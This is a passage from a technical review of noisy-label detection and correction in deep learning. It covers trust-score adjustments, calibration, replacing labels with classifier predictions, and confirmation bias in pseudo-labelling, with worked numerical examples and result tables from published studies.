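*Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors* (Kuan and Mueller, 2022) describes an adjustment that needs no calibration set. It reduces each class's predicted probability by the average probability that class receives among examples with that observed label, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Chibane and colleagues first add the largest of these averages to every class's probability so that no result is negative.

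If the averages are 0.60 for "spam" and 0.95 for "legitimate", and the classifier assigns a message probabilities of 0.40 for "spam" and 0.60 for "legitimate", the adjusted scores are 0.40 − 0.60 + 0.95 = 0.75 for "spam" and 0.60 − 0.95 + 0.95 = 0.60 for "legitimate". These rescale to 0.56 and 0.44. If the message's observed label is "spam", the label's trust score rises from 0.40 to 0.56.

Kuan and Mueller tested the adjustment to held-out confidence on image datasets, using a Swin Transformer, a modern image network. They measured how much more common errors were among the 100 least trusted images than in the whole dataset. The adjustment raised this ratio from 5.8 to 6.2 on a set of handwritten Roman numerals and lowered it from 5.0 to 4.3 on food photographs. It made no difference on the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10, where the ratio was already 11.1, about the maximum possible when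 9% of labels are wrong. Kuan and Mueller conclude that the adjustment does not reliably find more errors, though it may help if each class should get equal attention.

Chibane and colleagues found that the adjustment had little or no effect, but in their runs with AUM and small loss, it was probably not applied to the trust scores. Those runs gave exactly the same results with and without it on all 19 datasets. With two classes, the adjustment shifts the trust scores of one class relative to the other, so it should have changed some rankings in unbalanced data.

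The adjustment did have an effect with the other two detectors. With the agreement detector, it improved balanced accuracy on 11 datasets and lowered it on 4, much like isotonic regression (11 and 3). But some of its gains were smaller. On Yelp, the adjustment raised balanced accuracy from 69% to 76%, while isotonic regression raised it to 85%. With held-out confidence, the adjustment helped on 4 datasets and hurt on 6.

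### Evidence from deep networks

*Annotation Error Detection* (2022) tested whether calibration helps find label errors in text. Its models included transformers and other neural networks, and its tasks were classifying whole texts, labeling single words and marking phrases such as names. Four detection methods used the models' probabilities, with and without Platt scaling. The paper fitted the scaling to the dataset's original labels, in the same held-out portion that the methods then searched for errors.

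Calibration led to a statistically significant improvement in only 2 of the 12 combinations of method and task. One was confident learning on whole texts, where calibration added at most 3 points to the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels found. The other was a method called classification uncertainty, on the task of marking phrases. With 12 tests, one of the two results could be due to chance. After a standard correction for multiple tests, the result for phrases (p = 0.003) would still be significant, but the one for whole texts (p = 0.021) would not.

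In most cases, the median effect of calibration was not harmful, but results got worse for some individual models and datasets. When part of the data was set aside for calibration, the models lost more from having fewer training examples than they gained from better probabilities.

Söderberg's master's thesis at KTH, *The effect of model calibration on noisy label detection* (2023), combined AUM with three kinds of label smoothing on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Without smoothing, label noise lowered the networks' confidence and worsened their calibration. Smoothing prevented this, kept more of the correctly labelled images and made noise detection more accurate, but it did not improve the classifier trained on the filtered images. Söderberg's explanation is that removing as many wrong labels as possible matters more than keeping all the correct ones.

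The thesis does not isolate the effect of calibration, because smoothing also changes what a network learns. Still, smoothing improved detection without improving the final classifier, so an engineer should measure both.

### Signs that selection has failed

If one class has nearly vanished from the selected set, the trust scores are probably not comparable between classes. If the procedure keeps half of the images in the running example, each class should keep roughly 500 of its 1,000, unless its labels are unusually bad. If only 90 of the images labelled "cat" remain, the engineer can check 50 of the discarded ones by hand to see whether the labels or the scores are wrong. If most of those labels are correct, the engineer can use a separate cut-off for each class or recalibrate on checked examples.

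Dropping hard examples is more difficult to notice because it can happen within every class. Pleiss and colleagues tested a rival method, INCV, which filters by repeated cross-validation. It removed 27% of CIFAR-100's original training images and raised the test error from 33.0% to 38.2%, probably because many of those images were unusual but correctly labelled. A final classifier that does worse than one trained on all the data is a warning sign. Overall accuracy can stay high if the test set contains few unusual images, so rare kinds of image need a separate check.

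Confident errors are the hardest to detect because they get high trust scores and are selected along with the correct labels. Checking only the flagged labels misses these errors, so the engineer also needs to check a random sample of the selected ones.

*Annotation Error Detection* found many such errors in CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text with labelled names. Annotators had labelled some sports teams as places and others as organisations, so models learned both versions. Of 293 known errors, 165 were missed by more than three quarters of the detection methods, and about 75% of those 165 were inconsistencies of this kind. Methods that count how often the same words receive different labels found 63% of the moderately difficult inconsistencies, compared with 36% for classification uncertainty. Of the most difficult inconsistencies, the counting methods found 4% and classification uncertainty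 found none.

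## Replacing labels with the classifier's predictions

A label with a low trust score may be wrong, but the network's prediction may be wrong too. An engineer can replace the label with the prediction, blend the two, give the image less weight or leave the label alone.

### The break-even rule

Replacing labels reduces errors only if the predictions are right more often than the observed labels. Suppose a network disagrees with 1,000 observed labels, with 90% confidence in each prediction. If that confidence were accurate, replacing all 1,000 labels would leave 100 errors. But if the predictions are right in 450 cases, the observed labels are right in 500, and a third class is correct in the other 50, replacement raises the number of errors from 500 to 550.

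When a label and a prediction disagree, at most one of them is right. If both are wrong in a share u of disagreements, replacing the labels with the predictions reduces label errors only if the predictions are right in more than (1 − u)/2 of the disagreements. Here that threshold is 47.5%, so an accuracy of 45% is not enough.

The running example's network passes this test. When it disagrees with the observed labels, it is right 54% of the time and the labels are right 38% of the time, so replacing those labels with its predictions reduces the errors among them from about 1,970 to 1,470. But the rule treats all errors as equally harmful. A network's mistakes form patterns that the next network can learn, so it makes sense to require more than a bare majority.

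The rule also applies to blended labels. Fan and Li give the observed label a weight a and the prediction a weight b, and write r_obs and r_pred for their probabilities of being right. The ratio of correct to incorrect training signal is then

(a × r_obs + b × r_pred) / (a × (1 − r_obs) + b × (1 − r_pred))

If a is fixed above zero, raising b increases this ratio only if r_pred is larger than r_obs. With probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, the observed label alone gives a ratio of 1, and adding the prediction with equal weight lowers it to 0.90.

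### Bootstrapping

An early method for blending labels with predictions is bootstrapping, which Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, introduced for deep networks. At each training step, it replaces the label with

target = β × observed label + (1 − β) × prediction

The soft version uses the network's full list of probabilities as the prediction, and the hard version uses only the top class. Reed and colleagues expected the predictions to become more trustworthy as training went on, but they warned against distrusting the labels too much. According to *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019), they gave the prediction a fixed weight of 0.05 in the soft version and 0.2 in the hard version.

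Such small fixed weights slow memorisation but do not prevent it. Suppose an image of a dog has the observed label "cat", and the network gives it 97% "dog" and 3% "cat". Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the "dog" score down with a gradient of 0.97. With hard bootstrapping, the target is 80% "cat" and 20% "dog", so the gradient is 0.77. If the network trained only on this image, the probability of "dog" would fall until "cat" became the top class. The target would then become 100% "cat", and the network would memorise the wrong label.

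Soft bootstrapping changes even less if training treats the target as fixed during each step. The push is then exactly β times the ordinary one, or 0.92 here, and it disappears only when the network reproduces the observed label. If training also takes into account that the target depends on the network, the loss becomes

β × cross-entropy + (1 − β) × entropy of the prediction

This rewards low-entropy predictions, so it is the reverse of a confidence penalty. Zheng and colleagues object that minimising entropy tends to make a network predict a single class.

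*L2B* (2022) argues that using the same fixed weight for every image lets the network fit wrong labels and can produce poor corrections. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* instead sets the prediction's weight to the probability that the label is wrong, estimated from the image's loss much like DivideMix's trust score. This did better than the fixed weights.

Overconfidence can affect both the soft target and a weight that is based on the loss. Suppose a cat image is correctly labelled, but the network predicts "dog" with 97% confidence when 60% would be accurate. If the rest of the probability goes to "cat", the loss on the correct label is 3.5 instead of 0.9, so the label looks more doubtful and the prediction gets more weight. Even if the weight were 0.9 in both cases, the soft target would be 87% "dog" instead of 54%. The hard target would be 90% "dog" at either confidence,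 because it uses only the predicted class.

### Comparing two confidences

Zheng and colleagues built a replacement procedure on their theorem about low-confidence labels. For each image, they compute the likelihood ratio

ratio = confidence in the observed label / confidence in the top prediction

The procedure divides the network's probability for the observed label by its probability for the top prediction, and replaces the label with the top prediction if this ratio is below a threshold. For example, if the network gives the observed label "cat" 30% and its top prediction "dog" 60%, the ratio is 0.5. Zheng and colleagues recommend a threshold slightly below 1. At 0.95, the procedure replaces every label that differs from the top prediction, except in near ties such as 47% against 48%.

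They also prove a lower bound on the probability that a label is correct after the test. The bound weakens as the network's error e grows, as the chosen threshold moves away from the ideal one, and as more images have a correct label that is neither the observed label nor the prediction.

Rescaling with a single temperature has little effect on this test. The ratio depends only on the difference between two raw scores, so a temperature T changes it to ratio^(1/T). A threshold of 0.95 after scaling with T = 2 is equivalent to a threshold of 0.95² ≈ 0.90 before scaling, so scaling changes the result only for labels with original ratios between 0.90 and 0.95. Overconfidence matters more with a lower threshold. If the network's raw scores are twice as large as they should be, a ratio of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and a threshold of 0.4 leads to replacing a label that should have been kept. Lowering the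 threshold to 0.4² = 0.16 would correct this exactly, whatever the number of classes.

The full training procedure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 works as follows:

1. Train on the observed labels for 30 passes, before the network memorises much.
2. Add a second loss term that keeps the network close to its predictions at that point.
3. After 10 more passes, apply the ratio test to all training labels in every pass and continue training on the results.

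The table compares its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and with the best of the six other methods in the comparison.

| Noise | Ordinary training | Best other method | Ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 87.5% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| 40% symmetric | 83.1% | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| 60% symmetric | 76.4% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| 80% symmetric | 47.6% | 48.5% | 49.2% |
| 40% asymmetric | 84.5% | 86.4% | 89.2% |

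On Clothing1M, the paper gives this method's accuracy as both 71.5% and 71.7%, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training. In a run with 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the share of correct labels kept rising and test accuracy did not fall. However, these comparisons do not separate the effect of replacing labels from the effect of the added loss term, which also limits memorisation.

### Starting with the most confident predictions

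Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, replace labels in stages. After a warm-up on the observed labels, their method replaces a label only if the network predicts another class confidently enough to pass a threshold. It then trains on the new labels and repeats both steps until no label changes. After that, it lowers the threshold slightly and continues replacing labels and training. With two classes, the threshold might begin at 90% confidence and then fall to 89%.

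With more classes, the method compares the confidence in the top prediction with the confidence in the observed label. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference between the logarithms of the two confidences was more robust than the plain difference. This is equivalent to the likelihood ratio test with a threshold that starts low and gradually rises towards 1.

The approach assumes that clear images have few wrong labels, while ambiguous ones may have any number. For two classes, let η be the clean posterior of class 1. If η is at least 1/2 + t0, the probability that a clean label 1 flips to 0 must satisfy

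flip rate ≤ c1 × (1 − η)^(1 + c2)

for some positive constants c1 and c2, and the same applies to class 0 with the roles reversed. If both constants are 1, an image with a clean posterior of 0.9 can have a flip rate of at most 1%. Zhang and colleagues write that this covers noise that does not depend on the input. But the limit approaches zero for the clearest images, so the running example's constant 20% error rate violates it.

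A second assumption limits how far the network's probability for an image can be from the clean posterior. The gap must be at most

α × (share of wrong labels among images at least as clear) + ε

where α and ε are constants. With α = 1, ε = 0.02 and 10% of those labels wrong, the gap is at most 0.12, so the network classifies the image correctly if its clean posterior is above 0.62 or below 0.38. If corrections reduce the share of wrong labels to 4%, the gap shrinks to 0.06 and the network also gets somewhat less clear images right. Correcting the clearest images therefore makes the next group safer to correct. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and some further conditions, the final classifier picks the more probable class on all but a small share of inputs, in proportion to ε.

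Overconfidence can undo the benefit of replacing labels in stages. If a network gives every prediction 97% confidence, a first threshold of 90% replaces every label it disagrees with, including those on ambiguous images. If an overconfident network's confidence still ranks its predictions well, an engineer can start with the most confident 5% of disagreements instead of using a fixed threshold. This does not help if the network is overconfident mainly on its mistakes.

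*Is your noise correction noisy?* (Albert, Arazo and colleagues, 2023) lists results for the staged method on three sets of web photographs. The method scored 79.2% on aircraft, 76.2% on birds and 81.9% on cars, while ordinary training scored 60.8%, 64.4% and 60.6%. Other methods scored between 74.4% and 87.6% on these sets, so the results support the procedure as a whole but do not show how much the order of correction contributes.

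### When the corrections are wrong

In *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021) deliberately corrupted some of the label corrections to find out how wrong corrections affect the final classifier. They compared three methods on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, and each method also had 1,000 correctly labelled images. Two of the methods, MLaC and MSLC, trained on the corrected labels without allowing for mistakes in them.

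MLaC's accuracy fell steeply as more corrections were corrupted. MSLC gained little from correction to begin with, and under heavy corruption it did worse than it did without correction. FasTEN still benefited from correction under heavy corruption, and it did no worse than without correction even when all the corrections were corrupted.

Kye and colleagues designed FasTEN to treat corrected labels as noisy. At every training step, it uses a few of the clean images to estimate a new transition matrix for the current labels, then applies forward correction with that matrix. It replaces a label only if the network's confidence reaches a fixed threshold. If the confidence later falls below that threshold, the image gets its original label back, so a wrong correction can be undone.

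Kye and colleagues tested FasTEN's protection by corrupting the corrections at random. But a network's real mistakes concentrate on certain classes and images, and a single transition matrix may not describe them well. The estimated matrix was also overconfident, overstating the share of correct labels.

Most of FasTEN's accuracy on Clothing1M did not come from replacing labels. The method reached 77.1% without replacement and 77.8% with it.

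### Scoring the proposed label

Albert and colleagues check each proposed label before the network trains on it. They first use the loss to identify doubtful observed labels. For each image with a doubtful label, the network predicts the class of two slightly altered copies, and the sharpened average of these predictions becomes the pseudo-label. They then compute the "pseudo-loss", the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the network's prediction for the unaltered image.

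A low pseudo-loss means the predictions are confident and consistent. If the network clearly predicts "dog" for the copies but gives "dog" a probability of only 40% for the original, the pseudo-loss is about 0.92. If that probability is 99%, the pseudo-loss is about 0.01. A second mixture of two curves, fitted to the pseudo-losses, converts each pseudo-loss into a weight between 0 and 1. An overconfident network that makes the same mistake on all three versions of an image also produces a low pseudo-loss, so the wrong pseudo-label gets a high weight.

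Albert and colleagues call the pseudo-loss superior to confidence for finding correct pseudo-labels in their introduction, but in their experiment on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, they found it "on par" with confidence and entropy. All three became worse at identifying wrong pseudo-labels late in training, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias.

They also measured how much correction and weighting each contribute to test accuracy. In the last two rows, a second loss trains the network to give images with the same label similar internal features.

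| | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong labels | CIFAR-100, 20% wrong labels and 40% foreign images | Web images, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.3% | 59.5% | 46.4% |
| Correction | 74.5% | 69.2% | 55.1% |
| Correction with weights | 75.6% | 69.5% | 55.7% |
| Correction and feature loss | 76.2% | 70.1% | 58.6% |
| Correction and feature loss, with weights | 77.4% | 72.2% | 59.9% |

Correction alone raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points, so even unfiltered corrections did far more good than harm in these tests. Weighting by the pseudo-loss added another 0.4 to 2.1 points.

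The weights helped most when the feature loss was in use and the dataset contained foreign images, which belong to none of its classes. Any replacement label for such an image is wrong. When a pseudo-label is doubtful, the method therefore trains the network only to give different versions of the image similar features, not to make those features similar to those of other images in the pseudo-label's class.

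### When predictions repeat the observed labels

No replacement rule can repair a wrong label that the network has learned to predict. This was common in Fan and Li's CIFAR-100N results, where the prediction repeated the wrong label for 99.7% of mislabelled images with trust scores of roughly 0.65 or more. Among all images with such scores, correctly labelled or not, the predictions were correct for 74.7% and wrong with high confidence for 19.2%.

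The paper also gives counts for its own method, TRACE, on this dataset. We can use them to calculate what would happen if predictions replaced the observed labels.

| Trust in the observed label | Images | Wrong observed labels | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,466 | 9,993 | about 4,410 |
| Not low | 39,534 | 10,107 | about 9,980 |

Replacing the low-trust labels would remove more than half of their errors, although only 58% of the predictions for them are right. Replacing the rest would remove only about 130 errors, because the predictions match 98% of the wrong labels there. The 99.7% figure is therefore evidence that wrong labels can get high trust scores, but not that replacing low-trust labels does harm.

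In a smaller check on Clothing1M, Fan and Li used labels from a language model, GPT-5.6, as the reference for 800 images. Among the images with high trust scores, the classifier's predictions matched the observed label 93% of the time and the reference label 80%.

### Separate scores for labels and predictions

TRACE, which Fan and Li published in August 2026, scores the observed label and the prediction separately. The label's score combines three signals:

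- the probability, based on the loss, that the label is correct
- how well the image keeps the same close neighbours from the network's early layers to its later ones
- whether two networks predict the same class

The second signal uses the early layers because wrong labels distort them less. In the first group of layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, 29.0% of mislabelled images were closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of the right one, compared with 99.7% in the last group. The pattern does not hold for every network, since the share in the last group was only 20.9% for MobileNetV2.

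TRACE scores a label by adding 0.7 times the first signal to 0.3 times the second, and halves the score if the networks disagree. For example, if the signals are 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 0.34 when the networks agree and 0.17 when they disagree.

The prediction's score is its confidence by default. The two scores set the weights in the corrected label:

weight of the observed label = label score

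weight of the prediction = (1 − label score) × prediction score

TRACE divides both weights by their sum to form the new label. It also uses the sum, with a lower limit of 0.2, to set how much the image counts in training, so an image counts for less if both scores are low.

This protection depends on the network's confidence being accurate. If the network is overconfident, the separate score for its predictions has little effect. In the introductory example, the observed label "cat" had a trust score of 0.3, and the network gave "dog" 97%. The ordinary blend contained 68% "dog". TRACE lowers this only to 67% and gives the image almost full weight. If the network's confidence were 60%, TRACE would lower the share of "dog" from 42% to 35% and give the image a weight of 0.72.

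In an ablation on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, TRACE raised the final accuracy of an existing method, RoLR, from 74.7% to 76.2%. Multiplying the prediction's weight by its confidence accounted for only 0.24 points of this gain, from 75.86% to 76.10%, so most of it came from other changes.

On the same dataset, TRACE reduced the ECE of the pseudo-labels from 13.0% to 8.5% and raised their overall accuracy from 83.5% to 84.6%. Fan and Li emphasise a larger gain in accuracy, from 72.9% to 84.7%, on mislabelled images with low trust scores. But each method chose its own low-trust images, so these two accuracies were measured on different sets. With 20% noise, accuracy on mislabelled low-trust images rose from 76.5% to 93.0%, while accuracy over all pseudo-labels fell from 93.5% to 93.1%.

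*Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, May 2026) learns the two weights from 1,000 clean images. For each training image, the method estimates how much a small training step towards the observed label would reduce the loss on the clean images, and does the same for the predicted label. Each label's weight is proportional to the estimated reduction, or zero if the step would increase the loss. The method then rescales the weights within each batch.

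Suppose the benefits for the label and the prediction are 0.2 and 0 for the first image in a batch of three, 0.1 and 0.1 for the second, and 0 and 0 for the third. The rescaled weights are then 1.5 and 0, 0.75 and 0.75, and 0 and 0. The method can therefore use both the label and the prediction for one image and neither for another.

These weights do not simply increase with confidence. A training step towards a prediction that already has 97% confidence changes little, so its estimated benefit is small whether the prediction is right or wrong. But the method also uses confident predictions to refine its training labels, so overconfidence can still affect the result.

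Mao and colleagues infer from their ablation that separate weights work better than a single one. On CIFAR-10, averaged over 20% and 50% symmetric noise, a basic version with a single weight reached 92.1% accuracy, and a version with separate weights reached 94.3%. But the second version also used a modified form of mixup, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of separate weights. Adding the modified mixup to the basic version without the single weight gave 92.8%. With 90% noise, the weights fell to their lower limit and training stalled, and the method reached 88.2%, compared with 89.4% for UniCon.

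### Another meaning of "calibration"

*Noisy Prediction Calibration*, the method that Bae, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *From Noisy Prediction to True Label*, propose, does not match confidence to accuracy in the usual sense. It estimates the clean label from a trained network's prediction, using

P(clean label j) = Σ P(clean label j, given prediction k) × P(prediction k)

where the sum runs over all classes k and every probability also depends on the image. Suppose a network gives an image 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". If the clean label is "dog" in 40% of cases where the network predicts "cat" for such an image, and in 90% where it predicts "dog", the new probability of "dog" is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 55%. The predicted class has changed from "cat" to "dog", which temperature scaling could never do.

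A second model learns these conditional probabilities without clean labels. It starts from the classes of similar images on which the network is confident, so the network's confident mistakes can influence it. Bae and colleagues report higher accuracy for every classifier they tested it on. This is evidence that the correction method is useful, but it doesn't show that lower ECE helps.

### Choosing what to replace

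The threshold for replacing a label should be based on disagreements that someone has checked, not on the classifier's stated confidence. For example, an engineer might rank the 1,000 disagreements from the start of this section and split them into two groups by rank.

| Group | Disagreements | Predictions right | Observed labels right | Change in errors after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 300 | 210 | 75 | −135 |
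| The rest | 700 | 240 | 425 | +185 |

Replacing only the first group's labels reduces the number of errors by 135 instead of increasing it by 50. The engineer can check 200 randomly chosen disagreements in each group to estimate the difference between the two accuracies, with a standard error of at most 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell these groups apart, but not to decide whether to replace labels when the two accuracies are nearly equal.

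Hard labels suit groups where the predictions are clearly better, such as the first group here. They avoid passing inaccurate confidence on to the next network, but they give every accepted mistake a probability of 100%. Soft labels are better for mixed groups if their probabilities are calibrated on the disagreements, since an overconfident soft label that gives the predicted class 97% is hardly different from a hard one. For the 1,000 cases as a whole, a suitable soft label would give about 50% to the observed class, 45% to the predicted class and 5% to the others.

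If the observed label and the classifier's prediction are about equally reliable, the engineer should keep the label, since replacing it is unlikely to help and may introduce systematic errors. If both are usually wrong, as with foreign images, it is better to reduce the image's weight or remove it. Keeping a copy of the original labels lets the engineer undo a replacement if later checks contradict it.

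## Repeating the procedure on the classifier's own labels

After one round of corrections, an engineer can retrain the network on the new labels and correct them again. A second round can help, because a network trained on cleaner labels usually makes better predictions. But the new labels include some of the network's own mistakes, and repeated retraining can strengthen them, a problem called confirmation bias.

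Suppose an image in the running example is correctly labelled "cat", but the network predicts "dog" with 92% confidence. A rule that accepts predictions above 90% changes the label to "dog". Training on this hard label pushes the probability of "dog" towards 100%, so the wrong label looks more reliable in the next round, even though the network has received no new information about the image. Training on it can also make the network more confident that similar cats are dogs. Another cat image that was given an 85% probability of "dog" may now get 91%, and the rule will then change its label too.

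Overconfidence causes harm when the rule accepts a prediction. If only 75% of predictions like this one are right, a calibrated network would have 75% confidence, and the rule would leave the label alone. After the rule accepts a prediction, the effect of training depends on the pseudo-label. A network that trains on its own soft prediction for the same image learns nothing from it, as explained earlier. Its confidence rises only if some step makes the label more certain than the prediction.

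### Two rounds in numbers

These figures are invented for illustration. In the first round, the network accepts 5,000 predictions, of which 85% are right. Retraining makes it more confident, so it accepts another 2,000 predictions in the second round, of which only 75% are right. The first 5,000 do not change, because the network has memorised them. All other images keep their observed labels. In every group, 20% of the observed labels are wrong.

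| | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted predictions | 0 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Average confidence in them | – | 97% | 98% |
| Errors implied by that confidence | – | 150 | 140 |
| Actual errors among them | – | 750 | 1,250 |
| Wrong labels in the whole dataset | 2,000 | 1,750 | 1,850 |

Measured by confidence, the accepted labels improved slightly in the second round, but the number of errors among them rose by 500. The first round was worthwhile because it replaced 1,000 wrong observed labels with 750 wrong predictions. The second replaced 400 wrong labels with 500 wrong predictions, so the engineer should have stopped after the first.

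If the network's confidence had matched its accuracy in both groups, a threshold of 80% would have accepted the first group and rejected the second. Retraining changes the network's confidence, so the engineer would have to calibrate it before the first round and again after every round, using images it has not trained on.

### Fixed thresholds and sharpening

Most experiments on repeated pseudo-labelling come from semi-supervised learning, where a network has a few correctly labelled images and many unlabelled ones. As in domain adaptation, the unlabelled images have no wrong observed labels for the network to memorise. This makes confirmation bias easier to study, but it also makes the setting less like label cleaning.

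FixMatch, a widely used method from 2020, makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image. The weak copy is only flipped or shifted slightly, while the strong copy has large changes in colour or shape and a missing patch. If the network's confidence on the weak copy is at least 0.95, the class it predicts becomes a hard label for the strong copy. The network generates new pseudo-labels at every training step, so the loop runs thousands of times instead of in a few separate rounds.

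A similar method, UDA, has a threshold of 0.8 and uses soft labels, which it sharpens more strongly than DivideMix does. It raises the probabilities to the power 1/t with t = 0.4 and then rescales them, which turns 80% and 20% into 97% and 3%. DivideMix squares the probabilities, which is equivalent to t = 0.5. A higher t sharpens less, and t = 1 leaves the prediction unchanged.

Both methods train the network towards labels that are more certain than the predictions they came from. The threshold adds to this by selecting images on which the network is already confident. As its confidence rises, more images pass the threshold, and the network trains on them in the same way.

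Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, examined this effect in FixMatch and two methods with adaptive thresholds, FlexMatch and FreeMatch. They found that after some training, the weak and strong copies had the same top class for more than 80% of the accepted images. For these images, the loss on the strong copy is simply

loss = −log(largest probability)

Minimising this quantity, called the min-entropy, makes the network more confident in whatever class it already predicts, right or wrong. Minimising ordinary entropy has a similar effect but pushes uncertain predictions less strongly. With two classes and 60% confidence, the upward push on the top score is 0.40 for min-entropy and 0.10 for ordinary entropy. At 90% confidence, ordinary entropy pushes harder, at 0.20 compared with 0.10.

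Mishra and colleagues conclude that min-entropy locks in early mistakes before the network has learned enough to correct them. The threshold limits this effect, since the network must already be confident about the weak copy. But the push applies to the strong copy, and the network may still be quite uncertain about that one.

In their tests on CIFAR-100, all three methods were more accurate than a network trained only on the labelled images, but worse calibrated. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the raw scores for images of one class ranged from about −7 to 10 in the network trained only on labelled images, and from about −10 to 15 with FreeMatch. Wrong classes received higher scores too, so the network became more confident in its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

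### Soft labels, mixup and enough clean examples

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of the problem in deep networks. Its method first trains the network on the labelled images for 10 passes. It then gives each unlabelled image a soft pseudo-label and updates that label after every pass with the network's latest prediction.

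Soft labels worked better than hard ones but did not prevent confirmation bias, so Arazo and colleagues added mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They also required at least 16 correctly labelled images in each batch of 100. An ordinary batch would contain only about one when 500 of the 50,000 images are labelled. The table gives error rates on validation images.

| | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
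|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pseudo-labels only | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| With 16 clean images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

They also tracked how certain the network was when it was wrong. This certainty rose sharply during training without mixup and much less with it. With 500 labels, adding clean images to mixup cut the error from 32.1% to 13.7% but lowered certainty on wrong predictions only slightly. So the clean images must have helped mainly in some other way, most likely by giving the network more correct labels to learn from.

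The method also contains a term that pushes predictions towards higher confidence, because very soft labels give the network little guidance. With 500 labels, the error was lowest at the two middle weights for this term, 13.7% at 0.4 and 14.7% at 0.8, compared with 23.5% at 0.1 and 25.9% at 2.

### Averaging predictions with a Bayesian last layer

Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, tried to reduce confirmation bias by improving calibration during training. They replaced the network's last layer with a Bayesian one, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. For every unlabelled image, the method draws 50 sets of weights for this layer and computes a prediction from each. This adds only 2 to 5% to training time, because the rest of the network runs once.

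The average of the 50 predictions becomes the pseudo-label. To decide which pseudo-labels to accept, the method measures how much the top class's probability varies between draws. Suppose four draws give "dog" 90% each for one image, and 100%, 100%, 100% and 60% for another. The average is 90% in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 0.17 for the second, so the method is more likely to accept the first. On CIFAR-100, it accepts roughly the 75% of images with the smallest variation.

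Loh and colleagues added this layer to several methods. The table shows test accuracy and ECE on CIFAR-100 before and after the change. The last column adds accuracy and ECE to estimate average confidence. This works if a network is overconfident in every bin, because its ECE then equals its average confidence minus its accuracy.

| Method and labels | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
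| UDA, 400 | 44.0% → 59.7% | 0.491 → 0.310 | 93.1% → 90.7% |
| UDA, 4,000 | 72.9% → 75.3% | 0.185 → 0.167 | 91.4% → 92.0% |
| UDA, 10,000 | 77.3% → 78.3% | 0.153 → 0.136 | 92.6% → 91.9% |
| FixMatch, 400 | 56.4% → 59.0% | 0.366 → 0.331 | 93.0% → 92.1% |
| FixMatch, 4,000 | 74.2% → 74.8% | 0.183 → 0.171 | 92.5% → 91.9% |
| FixMatch, 10,000 | 78.1% → 78.1% | 0.147 → 0.139 | 92.8% → 92.0% |

The gains were largest with few labels, when the network depends most on its own predictions. With FixMatch and 10,000 labels, calibration improved slightly but accuracy did not.

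Loh and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to better calibration, but most of the improvement in ECE came from the gain in accuracy, since the implied confidence hardly changed. For UDA with 400 labels, the ECE fell by 18.1 points, 15.7 from higher accuracy and only 2.4 from lower confidence. They also report a strong correlation between ECE and accuracy across different settings of existing methods. This correlation follows automatically if a network's average confidence stays near 92% whatever its accuracy, because its ECE is then about 92% minus its accuracy.

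The training curves are better evidence of confirmation bias. With 400 labels, the accuracy of ordinary UDA and FixMatch rose and then fell. Their confidence kept rising after accuracy peaked, while the share of accepted pseudo-labels that were correct fell. With the Bayesian layer added to UDA, that share rose throughout training.

### What caused the gain

Besides changing the last layer, the new version of UDA selects pseudo-labels by variation instead of confidence and sharpens them much less, with t = 0.9 instead of 0.4. Sharpening now raises a prediction of 80% to 82%, whereas the original raised it to 97%. Loh and colleagues tested these changes step by step on CIFAR-100.

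| Version of UDA | 400 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0% | 72.9% |
| With averaged predictions | 48.3% | 73.0% |
| With less sharpening as well | 54.2% | 74.5% |
| With selection by variation as well | 59.7% | 75.3% |

Averaging contributed the least in both columns. It added 0.1 points with 4,000 labels and 4.3 points with 400, but the 4.3 points may not all come from averaging, because the threshold in that test was 0.95 instead of UDA's usual 0.8.

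The gain from reducing sharpening depends on the selection method. With 400 labels, reducing sharpening added 5.9 points when the method selected by confidence, but only 1.8 points (57.9% to 59.7%) when it selected by variation. Softer labels and better selection seem to protect against some of the same errors.

The last step changes both which pseudo-labels the network trains on and how many. A confidence threshold of 0.95 keeps every prediction above it, however many there are, whereas selection by variation keeps about 75% of images once training is under way. A fairer comparison would select the same share of images by confidence. Without it, we cannot tell whether variation is a better signal than confidence or whether 75% is a better share to keep.

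Drawing more sets of weights also raised accuracy. With 400 labels, it was 50.0% with 2 draws, 58.1% with 5 and 59.7% with 50. More draws improve both the averaged prediction and the estimate of its variation, so this result does not separate their effects either.

### Penalising large gaps between scores

Mishra and colleagues changed less. They kept each method's selection rule and hard labels, and added a penalty to the loss for accepted images whose two copies have the same top class:

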